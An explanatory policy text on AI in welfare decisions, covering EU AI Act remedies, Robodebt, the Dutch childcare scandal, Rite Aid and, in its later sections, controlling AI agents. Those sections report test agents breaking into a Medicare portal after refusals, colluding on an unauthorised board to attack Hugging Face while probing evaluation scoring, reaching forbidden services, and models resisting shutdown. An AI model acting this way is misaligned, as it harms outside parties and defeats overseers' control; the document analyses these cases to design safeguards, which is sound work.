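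An organisation has a month to answer a request for review, and two more months if the request is complex. In the city, most people get their money back within three weeks by complaining, so a request under Article 22 may be slower. Asking for a review also does not unfreeze the payment, so if her rent is due, she needs an appeal under national benefits law and perhaps an interim court order.

According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, the European Commission's proposed rewrite of Article 22 would move it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a compromise text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, dropped the change. The existing wording stands unless the final law changes it.

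Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 misses, because it applies even when a caseworker made the final decision. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the role a high-risk system played and the main elements of the decision. The city might have to tell the recipient that the system flagged a gap between two income figures and that the caseworker did not look at her payslip. She could use that explanation in an appeal, but Article 86 does not itself oblige the city to change anything.

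Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that an organisation has broken the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant need not be the person harmed, so a tenants' association could complain after seeing several evictions. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but it does not have to decide the recipient's case or restore her payment. Although one complaint may achieve little, 40 similar ones could alert the authority to a fault that the city has missed.

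### The right to a human decision

These rules assume that people are better off if a human is involved. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Huq (2020) points out that no jurisdiction has precisely defined such a right. He considers whether it would make decisions more accurate, let people take part and receive reasons, make the state treat each case individually, or prevent harm to others. He concludes that none of these aims justifies a general right.

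A right to have a human decide from the start can make decisions less accurate. If the city's caseworkers alone would wrongly freeze 150 payments a month, against 60 for the system with its reviewers, this right would cause 90 more wrongful freezes a month. Huq would instead give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. A system is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that about 80% of the people it rates as 80% likely to be ineligible are ineligible. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his aim as better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

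A perfectly calibrated system can still recommend freezing the payments of 100 people when 20 of them are entitled to the money. Telling one of those 20 that the scores are right on average does not answer her claim. Arguments from dignity start from this problem. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reply to the view that machines are an improvement because human judgement is flawed. They argue that decisions about people involve special moral and emotional considerations. On a dignity-based view, a woman who may lose her home is owed a hearing from someone who understands what that means and takes responsibility for the decision, even if the freeze turns out to be correct.

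Huq's side can fairly respond that a caseworker who clicks through 500 freezes in an afternoon gives nobody such a hearing. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) finds that the right in Article 22 has secured neither accuracy nor dignity, and proposes legal mechanisms that foster human agency instead. Supporters of the right can still defend it on political grounds, since people may reasonably want a human decision even if the right cannot be derived from first principles. Shany (2023) observes that advocates of new human rights have in practice relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support.

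The dignity argument supports a hearing after a decision more strongly than it supports having a human make every decision. That points towards the individual right to contest AI decisions that Kaminski and Urban (2021) defend in *The Right to Contest AI*. They model this right on due process and would add it to general regulation. The right would not be enough alone, because some people would not use it. At the complaint rates assumed earlier, about 71 of the 100 people whose payments the city wrongly freezes would complain. The other 29 would get no hearing, so the city would still need to check for errors itself.

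### The official chain in the AI Act

The official process begins with the deployer. Under Article 26(5), if a deployer has reason to think a high-risk system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and promptly inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. "Risk" here means the potential for harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose.

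The operator judges what is acceptable, so this duty is weakest when people most need it. The city has known since its first tests that the system recommends 100 wrongful freezes a month. It might consider 100 acceptable and 300 unacceptable, or it might never set a limit.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority. The deadline depends on what happened, and runs from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident:

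| Serious incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement affecting several countries | 2 days |

The provider must report sooner if it establishes a link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, before the deadline. It must also investigate, but until it has informed the authority, it may not change the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

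The city's wrongful freezes would count as a serious incident if they discriminated against an ethnic minority, because EU equality law covers social security. A misread payslip is a less clear case because it breaches national benefits law, not EU law, although a lawyer could argue that the city also broke its GDPR duty to keep personal data accurate.

Bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality and data protection authorities, can obtain a system's documentation under Article 77. In 2026 the European Union changed the article so that these bodies request it through the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the provider or deployer where necessary. The market surveillance authority must respond "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. Rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask an operator directly.

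Under Article 79, the authority evaluates a system when it has sufficient reason to think the system presents a risk. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most 15 working days. If the operator does not comply, the authority can impose provisional measures. A withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while a recall returns it to the provider or disables it where it is already in use. A withdrawal alone would leave the city's copy running, so recipients in the city would need a correction or a recall.

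The evaluation has no deadline, and this could matter more than all the deadlines that do exist. Suppose the faulty update wrongly freezes payments to 200 more people a month and the city does nothing. If the provider reports after 15 days and the authority halts the system within the seven days that Article 73 gives it to respond, about 147 people are harmed. If the authority instead spends 60 days on an evaluation and then gives the city three weeks to act, 640 people are harmed.

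If the same provider built both the city's system and the general-purpose AI model it runs on, the provider instead reports incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The office forwards the reports to the authority in the provider's country, which may not be where the recipients live. A national authority that wants the office to act against the provider may wait up to four months for an answer. The city itself would remain under national supervision.

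Most of this chain is formally in force but does little yet:

| Article | Applies from | Present limit |
|---|---|---|
| 26(5): suspend and notify | 2 December 2027 for the city's kind of system | No duty yet |
| 73: report incidents | 2 August 2026 | Covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining them do not apply yet |
| 77: access for rights bodies | 2 August 2026 | Providers need not yet keep most of the relevant documents |
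| 79: correct, withdraw or recall | 2 August 2026 | Authorities can enforce only duties that already apply, such as the bans |
| 85: complain | 2 August 2026 | Same limit as Article 79 |
| 86: get an explanation | 2 August 2026 | Covers only high-risk systems |

Because systems already in use have a grace period, the city's recipients may have to wait until August 2030 for full protection. Penalties are also uncertain. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* gives a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for most breaches by operators, but each country decides to what extent public bodies can be fined.

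### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long a government can keep a program running after its own lawyers have raised doubts about it. The scheme used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. The agency spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the fortnights of the year, then compared the result with the income she had reported.

Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in six months of work, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other six. She truthfully reports no income while on benefits. An automated system averages her earnings over the whole year, which gives A$500 in each of 26 fortnights. If benefits fall by half of any income above A$100 a fortnight, the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$2,600 in total, although she owes nothing.

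The agency asked people to explain such differences and treated those who did not as debtors. It then took money from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment (Beach, 2026), dates the scheme from about July 2015 to November 2019, including the period before it expanded in 2016. The scheme claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

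In-house lawyers at the social services department gave the first warning in late 2014, before the scheme began. They advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. A document for ministers in February 2015 mentioned that new legislation would be needed. By March, the cabinet proposal said that no new legislation was needed and left out the word "averaging".

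Many recipients won appeals to a tribunal, which repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. The government did not change the scheme or appeal to a level where the rulings would have been public, so each victory helped only the person who had appealed. Beach considers the illegality to have been certainly clear by 2017, two and a half years before the scheme stopped. About 250,000 people received debts in that period, assuming the debts were spread evenly over time.

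Litigation finally made the government change course. After Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the agency recalculated her debt as zero, which removed much of the reason for a court to rule on it. During Deanna Amato's later case, the government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and then conceded in court that her debt had no valid basis.

Redress for Robodebt is taking longer than the scheme lasted. In 2021 the Australian government settled a class action for A$112 million, mostly as interest for people whose money it had taken. The terms also barred it from pursuing certain invalid debts, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* puts this first settlement at A$1.8 billion, which probably includes refunds and cancelled debts.

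A royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants had never seen. The documents supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the court set aside the earlier settlement orders and approved a new deal of up to A$548.5 million on top of the first payment. Of the new amount, A$475 million is for compensation, including a A$35 million commission for the company that funded the case.

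Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 claimants have registered. After the commission, the settlement leaves an average of about A$3,500 for each of them. Claimants can take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 if they qualify, or submit evidence for an individual assessment. Relatives can claim for a psychiatric illness if the debt contributed to someone's death. The last payments are due by the end of July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme stopped.

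### The Dutch childcare benefits model

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of error or fraud. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores but were not told why they had scored high. Until October 2018, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

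The model selected people for officials to examine, but the worst harm came from how officials reclaimed benefits. If a parent could not prove that she had paid a small part of the childcare costs herself, officials could demand the whole year's benefit back. A gap of a few hundred euros could lead to a debt of €10,000. Many families fell into debts they could not repay.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice. In August the national ombudsman also called for compensation for 232 families. Parents had also been suing, but the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. The authority stopped using the risk model in 2020. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

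The number of people the model harmed is unknown, because the official count of victims also includes parents it never selected. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the authorities had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Palmen signed the report's introduction as the state secretary responsible for redress.

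Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average award is €40,418. The formula includes €500 for every half-year from the first bad news until the decision on compensation, so a parent who waited 11 years would receive €11,000 for the wait. The Dutch Senate records total payments of more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025 (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

The authorities made mistakes in the repair too. About 14,740 recognised victims, a third of the total, failed the first check and were recognised only after a fuller assessment. The authorities had received 19,903 objections and dealt with 11,200. They at least partly upheld 37% of the objections that received a formal decision. According to Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications service, the government still aims to compensate all parents financially by the end of 2027, and another 286 parents applied for compensation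 for additional losses in April and May 2026.

### Rite Aid

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. The system compared the faces of customers in hundreds of shops with a database that included many poor-quality images. When it reported a match, staff might follow the customer, search them or call the police.

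The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, one of which led staff to search an 11-year-old girl. False matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian communities. In five days, a single image in the database set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops, though one person is unlikely to have visited that many in that time.

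Rite Aid had an early warning, since a supplier's contract disclaimed any promise of accuracy. According to the FTC, the company did not test the system's accuracy before using it or track false matches afterwards. It switched the system off in July 2020, while Reuters was investigating it.

The FTC acted in December 2023, more than three years later. Its order banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance, and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. The order did not compensate customers, and without a proper count of false matches it would have been hard to know whom to pay. Rite Aid closed its last shops in 2025.

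### What would have shortened the delays

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Rite Aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | In-house lawyers, late 2014 | In-house lawyer, March 2017 | Supplier's disclaimer of accuracy |
| What stopped it | Lawsuits, November 2019 | Court ruling on repayments, October 2019; authority ended the model in 2020 | The company, during a press investigation, July 2020 |
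| Time from warning | About 5 years | 31 months to the ruling | Up to nearly 8 years of use |
| People harmed | About 433,000 | 43,753 recognised victims, not all selected by the model | Unknown |
| Compensation | Refunds, A$112 million and up to A$475 million more | Over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025 | None under the order |

Easier access to the courts would probably have helped most in Australia. If one recipient or an association could have obtained a ruling on whether averaging was lawful, the agency could not have ended the case by cancelling one debt. Dutch parents reached the highest court, but it accepted the harsh repayments for years, so a right to sue shortens a delay only if judges are willing to question how an agency applies the law.

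EU consumer organisations can bring joint claims over breaches of the AI Act, because the articles linking it to the law on representative actions have applied since 27 July 2026. Such claims would suit a case like Rite Aid's, but benefit recipients are probably not consumers in their dealings with the city, so they would need a similar right under national law.

Better access to records would have helped in all three cases. The Robodebt documents became public only after the first settlement, and some Dutch parents received their own files with most pages blacked out. Rite Aid's customers could not easily have proved a false match that the company had never recorded. Article 77 gives rights bodies access only to records that a provider or deployer has kept, so it would not help them find out how many false matches occurred if nobody had counted them.

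The AI Act also extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it. Such protection matters, but the Australian lawyers and Palmen had already warned their superiors, who were free to ignore them. When operators receive written legal advice that a system is probably unlawful, they should have to send it to an outside body within, say, 14 days. An agency might then ask its lawyers for less candid advice, so the rule should also cover warnings that nobody requested.

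A regulator with the power to order a halt could have made the biggest difference. Ombudsmen examined both benefits schemes in 2017 but could only recommend changes. If the Australian ombudsman had been able to stop Robodebt that summer, perhaps 250,000 people would have escaped a false debt. He could already demand documents, but the royal commission later found that officials had misled his office, so he might not have known that he should order a halt even if he could. Under the AI Act, a regulator could demand documents about a system like the Dutch one and order a halt to its use. Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, because software that only averages income is not an AI system.

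### The cost of mistaken halts

A regulator's power to stop harmful systems also lets it stop useful ones. If an authority orders the city to hold all freezes for a month, the city pays about €360,000 to people who are no longer entitled. If the authority orders five such halts and finds a real fault only once, the city pays €1.8 million to prevent 200 extra wrongful freezes, or €9,000 for each. The halts would also prevent the 100 wrongful freezes in each normal month, bringing the total to 700 people and the cost to about €2,600 per person.

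Halting a system can cause harm as well as expense, for example if new applicants wait longer for their first payment. Providers may also be reluctant to report an incident if they expect the authority to switch off their product, and could spend the 15 days looking for reasons to doubt that the system caused the harm.

But the expected savings from a system can prove illusory. The Australian government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years from a package of measures, mostly through Robodebt. It later refunded what it had wrongly collected and agreed to pay up to A$660.5 million more in the two settlements. Late compensation is also imprecise. When Dutch senators asked how often compensation exceeded the actual damage, the government could tell them only how much it had paid. About 60% of victims had received the €30,000 minimum, regardless of their losses.

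An authority can reduce the cost of mistaken halts by ordering narrower ones. Five one-month halts limited to people with irregular wages would cost the city €270,000, even if four were mistaken. If the authority has to stop every freeze, the city should be able to get a court to review the order within days, while payments continue.

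## Keeping control of AI agents

The city's system only recommends freezes, so people can review its output before any payment is frozen. An AI agent uses software tools to take a series of actions toward a goal, with little or no step-by-step instruction. If the city told an agent to find overpayments, the agent might look up tax records, write to employers, read their replies and freeze payments, choosing each step based on the last.

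The office can hold a monthly list of 500 freezes for review, but an agent's actions each take effect immediately, so harm can occur before anyone reviews them. An agent that takes 2,000 actions in 24 hours takes one every 43 seconds, so it completes almost three more while a caseworker spends two minutes reading about one.

The agent may also do things that nobody assessed. The city assessed the risk of wrongful freezes but never considered that an agent might write to a recipient's employer and reveal that she claims benefits. The agent's purpose is the same as before, and the AI Act classifies systems mainly by purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines would at least treat linked agents with a shared high-risk purpose as one system, but knowing an agent's purpose is still little help in predicting the steps it will take.

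### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an agent from the American company OpenAI gained unauthorised access to an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Researchers normally use the portal to get aggregated data. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model and had given it a research task on public spending on medicines. The portal refused the agent some information, but the agent went on to retrieve both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", according to *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine.

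This was a very safe use of AI if judged by its purpose. An assessor might have asked whether the agent would add up the spending correctly, but would have had little reason to consider Services Australia, which runs the portal and had no part in the test.

The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the government called the impact minor. But the government has not published its full review, so the public has to rely on what OpenAI and the agencies say.

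The delays are better documented, because the government had to give parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from them, in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
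| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff find the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the breach and another 29 to report it, and Services Australia took five days to close the portal. When an agent harms an outsider, the time the operator takes to tell the victim adds to the delays in detecting the harm, deciding how to respond and stopping it.

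OpenAI found the breach only because a larger incident in July had led it to search old records of billions of test and training runs. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by October the search was costing more than US$500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised processors. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the search goes back only to November 2025.

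Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He called the response "not good enough" and said it was better to inform people even with partial information. DEWR had waited for the same reason when it had only draft legal advice on its cancelled payments. The reason was weaker in OpenAI's case, because a mistaken warning would have taken up some staff time at Services Australia and perhaps left a statistics website offline for a few days.

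Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not written. No alarm at the company that ran the agent or the agency that ran the portal led anyone to act.

The first official account was also too reassuring. In September ministers said that agents had visited three other Australian sites and that the visits appeared normal. The documents show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to the Medicare portal. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. Early reports are worth having, but whoever sends one should also have to correct any errors in it.

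OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's claim that this allowed the company to tell New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. That is much faster than the 83 days between the Medicare breach and the email, but this is only one case, as described by the company itself.

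### Australia's response

In early written advice to Albanese on 12 October, the inquiry's committee called for independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report followed in November with 46 recommendations. These include active monitoring of risks, clear deadlines for reporting incidents, and evaluators with "employee-like access" to a company's systems, according to *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) by the law firm Piper Alderman. Companies that train models abroad could meet the same requirements through a network of AI safety institutes.

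An evaluator inside OpenAI could have shortened the 29-day delay by telling Services Australia herself. She would have been less help during the first 54 days, when OpenAI's own staff apparently did not know about the breach either. Shortening that period would have required the alarm that OpenAI added later.

The committee also wants to stop regulators from basing penalties on what companies are required to report about possible unauthorised activity, though regulators could still investigate independently. A company that expects a fine for what it finds has a reason to search less carefully, and if OpenAI had not searched its own records, regulators might not have known of any incident to punish. The protection may still seem too generous to a company whose agent broke into a government website. It would be easier to defend if it lapsed when a company missed the reporting deadline.

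On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a separate review by its own agencies. One recommendation asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, as the blog Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out. Ministers went further and announced a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report quickly, with legislation planned for introduction in 2027. Until it passes, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose incidents. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged this to parliament.

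The Australian government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The federal police have not investigated the Medicare breach, because nobody has formally reported it to them as a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

### Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

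The larger incident was an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found four days later that its own agents, which were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation, had probably carried it out.

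METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. Someone watching only one agent would have had little chance of understanding what the group was doing.

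OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another training run reached an outside service it was not supposed to use. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. It also postponed a new model on safety grounds within days of the Australian disclosure, according to a BBC report relayed by Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

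These pauses show that a large developer can stop work on its most valuable products. But OpenAI decided when to start each pause, and it also decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume work.

In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies the lack of a power to stop unsafe development as a gap in the law. The committee wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, and could also suspend services, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Including testing is sensible because the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches both happened during tests, and a law that applied only after a model's release would not have covered them.

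### Least necessary access and isolation

The simplest way to prevent an agent from misusing a tool is not to give it the tool. Under the principle of least necessary access, an agent gets only the records and permissions it needs for its current task, and loses them when the task ends. To check one recipient's income, the city's agent needs her file and her tax record for perhaps an hour. It doesn't need the other 9,999 files or permission to change the tax record.

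An agent with narrow access will often lack a permission it needs, and staff will have to grant it. A busy administrator who gets many of these requests may give the agent permanent access to everything. The city should therefore make permissions expire automatically and check each month which ones the agent has used.

Isolation limits where an agent can act. The city could run its agent in a closed environment that connects only to the benefits database and the tax office, behind a barrier the agent cannot control. Given the Hugging Face attack, the city should have specialists test the barrier rather than trust the supplier's diagram. It should also treat any attempt by the agent to reach another system as a reason to pause it.

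Rejected requests should trigger a separate alert. The Medicare portal rejected some of the agent's requests, and a person who had seen those rejections could have ended the task within minutes. If another system rejects three requests in a row from the city's agent, the software around the agent could suspend it until a caseworker has looked at what it was trying to do. Many of these pauses would have harmless causes, such as the tax office's website being down.

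### Approval graded by the action

An agent with narrow access can still do harm with the permissions it has, so a person should approve some of its actions first. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026), which is voluntary, recommends checkpoints for human approval, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions. The city could grade its agent's actions like this:

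| Action | Can the office undo it? | Effect on the recipient's rights | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file for the current case | No, but little changes | Small, if the agent needs the file | Allowed and logged |
| Draft a letter | Yes | None until somebody sends it | Allowed and logged |
| Ask the recipient for a payslip | Not once she has read it | Small | Allowed, with a limit per person |
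| Write to her employer | No | Serious, because it reveals that she claims benefits | A caseworker approves |
| Freeze a payment | Usually, after about three weeks | Serious | A caseworker approves after reading the file |
| Freeze a payment when she is behind on her rent | Perhaps not | Very serious | A caseworker approves, and the freeze waits two weeks |
| Delete a record | No | Serious, if she needs it for an appeal | The agent has no such permission |

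The two middle columns need to be separate because either alone can mislead. A letter to an employer costs the recipient no money, but nobody can make the employer forget it. The office can reverse most freezes, but a freeze is still among the worst things the agent can do to someone.

A caseworker who approves actions one at a time may miss the harm they cause together. Six requests for a payslip in a fortnight could frighten a recipient into giving up her claim, even though a single request is reasonable. The city can add limits on totals, such as two letters per person per month and 30 freezes per day. At 500 freezes a month, an ordinary working day would have about 24.

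### How much approval people can give

Suppose the city's agent takes 2,000 actions a day and 5% of them need approval. At two minutes each, the 100 approvals take three hours and 20 minutes of somebody's full attention. Approving all 2,000 actions would take about 67 hours a day, more than eight people could do in eight-hour shifts.

The two minutes may be enough to approve a letter, but a freeze takes about 20. If 24 of the 100 approvals are freezes, those alone take eight hours. The other 76 take about two and a half hours, so the office needs more than one full-time caseworker just to make these decisions. If a manager planned for only 200 minutes, the caseworkers would probably keep up by reading less.

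Sending more actions for approval leaves the caseworker less time to review each one unless the office adds staff. If the share of actions needing approval rises from 5% to 10% and she still has 200 minutes, her time per action falls from two minutes to one, and automation bias is likely to increase.

The share of serious mistakes that human approval stops is the share that reach a reviewer multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer catches. Suppose a city's rules send 90% of serious mistakes to a caseworker, and she catches 40% of the ones she sees. Approval then stops 36% of all serious mistakes. Rules that sent her every serious mistake would raise this only to 40%, while catching 60% of the ones she already sees would raise it to 54%. The city should therefore spend its money on giving her more time and better information before it writes more rules.

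*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. As they gain experience, many people seem to move from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being "on the loop").

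These figures may reflect skill, since an experienced programmer may know when an agent is going wrong and step in only then. They could also reflect people getting tired of clicking "approve". The data count interruptions but not the mistakes people missed, so it is unclear which explanation is right. Programmers can also usually restore an earlier version of their code. A benefits office that copied their habits would rely on interruptions to stop letters and freezes that may have taken effect 43 seconds earlier.

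The same study estimated that only 0.8% of the actions taken through Anthropic's programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, the city's agent would take 16 irreversible actions a day, and approving them at two minutes each would take about half an hour. But an AI model made the estimate, and irreversible actions would probably make up a higher share at a benefits office than at a software company.

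### Logs and a shutdown outside the agent's control

An agent's log has to record its actions as well as its final result. For each action, the city would want to know which tool the agent used, what it read, which permission it relied on, whether another system refused the request, and who approved the action. The agent should be able to add to the log but not change existing entries.

At 2,000 actions a day, the log grows by 730,000 entries a year, and nobody will read them all. OpenAI's search shows how burdensome it can be to search old records after something has gone wrong. The city would do better to have software check each entry immediately for refusals, unfamiliar systems and unusual totals, while caseworkers read a random sample.

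A second log also helps. After OpenAI's email, Services Australia checked its own logs to make sure the agent had done no more than the company said. The city could regularly compare its agent's log with the tax office's record of who requested which files. Any entry that appears in only one needs an explanation.

Stopping an agent also takes more care than stopping a monthly list. The agent may have started copies of itself or queued instructions, and part of the work will continue if the stop misses these. It may also be halfway through a task. If it freezes a payment before sending the notice, a stop between the two steps leaves the recipient without money or an explanation. The designer can avoid this by ordering the steps so they are safe to interrupt, with the notice first and the freeze last.

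A city must be able to stop its AI agent even if the agent doesn't cooperate. Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported in *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025) that some models interfered with their own shutdown in tests. A city can prepare for this without knowing how likely it is, by using controls the agent can't access to cancel its permissions in the benefits database and cut its link to the payment office. A good rehearsal would use a test copy of the agent that ignores every request to stop, and check whether the benefit freezes stop anyway.

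### The off-switch game

Designers could also give a machine a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses this idea using a simple mathematical model with one machine and one person. The machine can act, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person allow it or switch the machine off.

Let U be the value of the action to the person. The person knows U, while the machine has only probabilities for it. The machine wants whatever is best for the person, and switching off is worth 0. Suppose the machine thinks that U is +10 with a probability of 60% and −20 with a probability of 40%:

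| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| Switch off | 0 |
| Defer | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Deferring is best because the person allows the action when it is good, which keeps the +10, and stops it when it is bad, so the result is 0 instead of −20.

The same reasoning holds for any probabilities. Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over all the possibilities. Deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the person picks the better of U and 0 each time. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0, so deferring is worth at least as much as acting or switching off. The machine gains most from deferring when it is very unsure whether the action is good.

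This result depends on the machine aiming at what the person wants and the person always recognising what that is. Deference also protects only the interests counted in U. If U measures the council's savings, an agent could defer perfectly to the council and still harm recipients. The result gives designers a reason to build machines that are uncertain about people's goals, but it is not evidence that today's agents behave this way.

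### When the person errs or the machine is certain

Suppose the person at the switch in the example is a city caseworker who stops 40% of bad actions and wrongly stops 3% of good ones. Deferring to her is then worth 0.97 × 6 − 0.6 × 8, or about 1. This is much less than 6, but still better than acting or switching off. If she approves everything, deferring is worth −2, the same as acting without her.

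Now suppose the machine is 99% sure that the action is good:

| Choice | 60% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act | −2 | 9.7 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect reviewer | 6 | 9.9 |
| Defer to the city's caseworker | 1.0 | 9.5 |

In the second case the machine expects to do better by acting alone, because the caseworker would stop a few of the many good actions and catch fewer than half of the rare bad ones. A machine that is completely certain expects no benefit from even a perfect reviewer, because it expects her to agree every time. Any delay, or any chance that she makes a mistake, then gives it a reason to avoid her.

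This would be reasonable if the agent's confidence were justified. But suppose the agent is 99% sure of each freeze it proposes and only 80% of them are correct, as with the city's present system. Acting alone is then actually worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring to the caseworker is worth about 5.4, although the agent calculated that asking her would be worse. Overconfidence therefore makes an agent less likely to ask for help when people most need it to.

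The office, not the agent, should therefore decide which actions need approval. It can check the agent's confidence against the results of appeals and random samples. If only 80% of the freezes that the agent rates as 99% certain turn out to be right, the approval rule for freezes should be based on the 80% figure.
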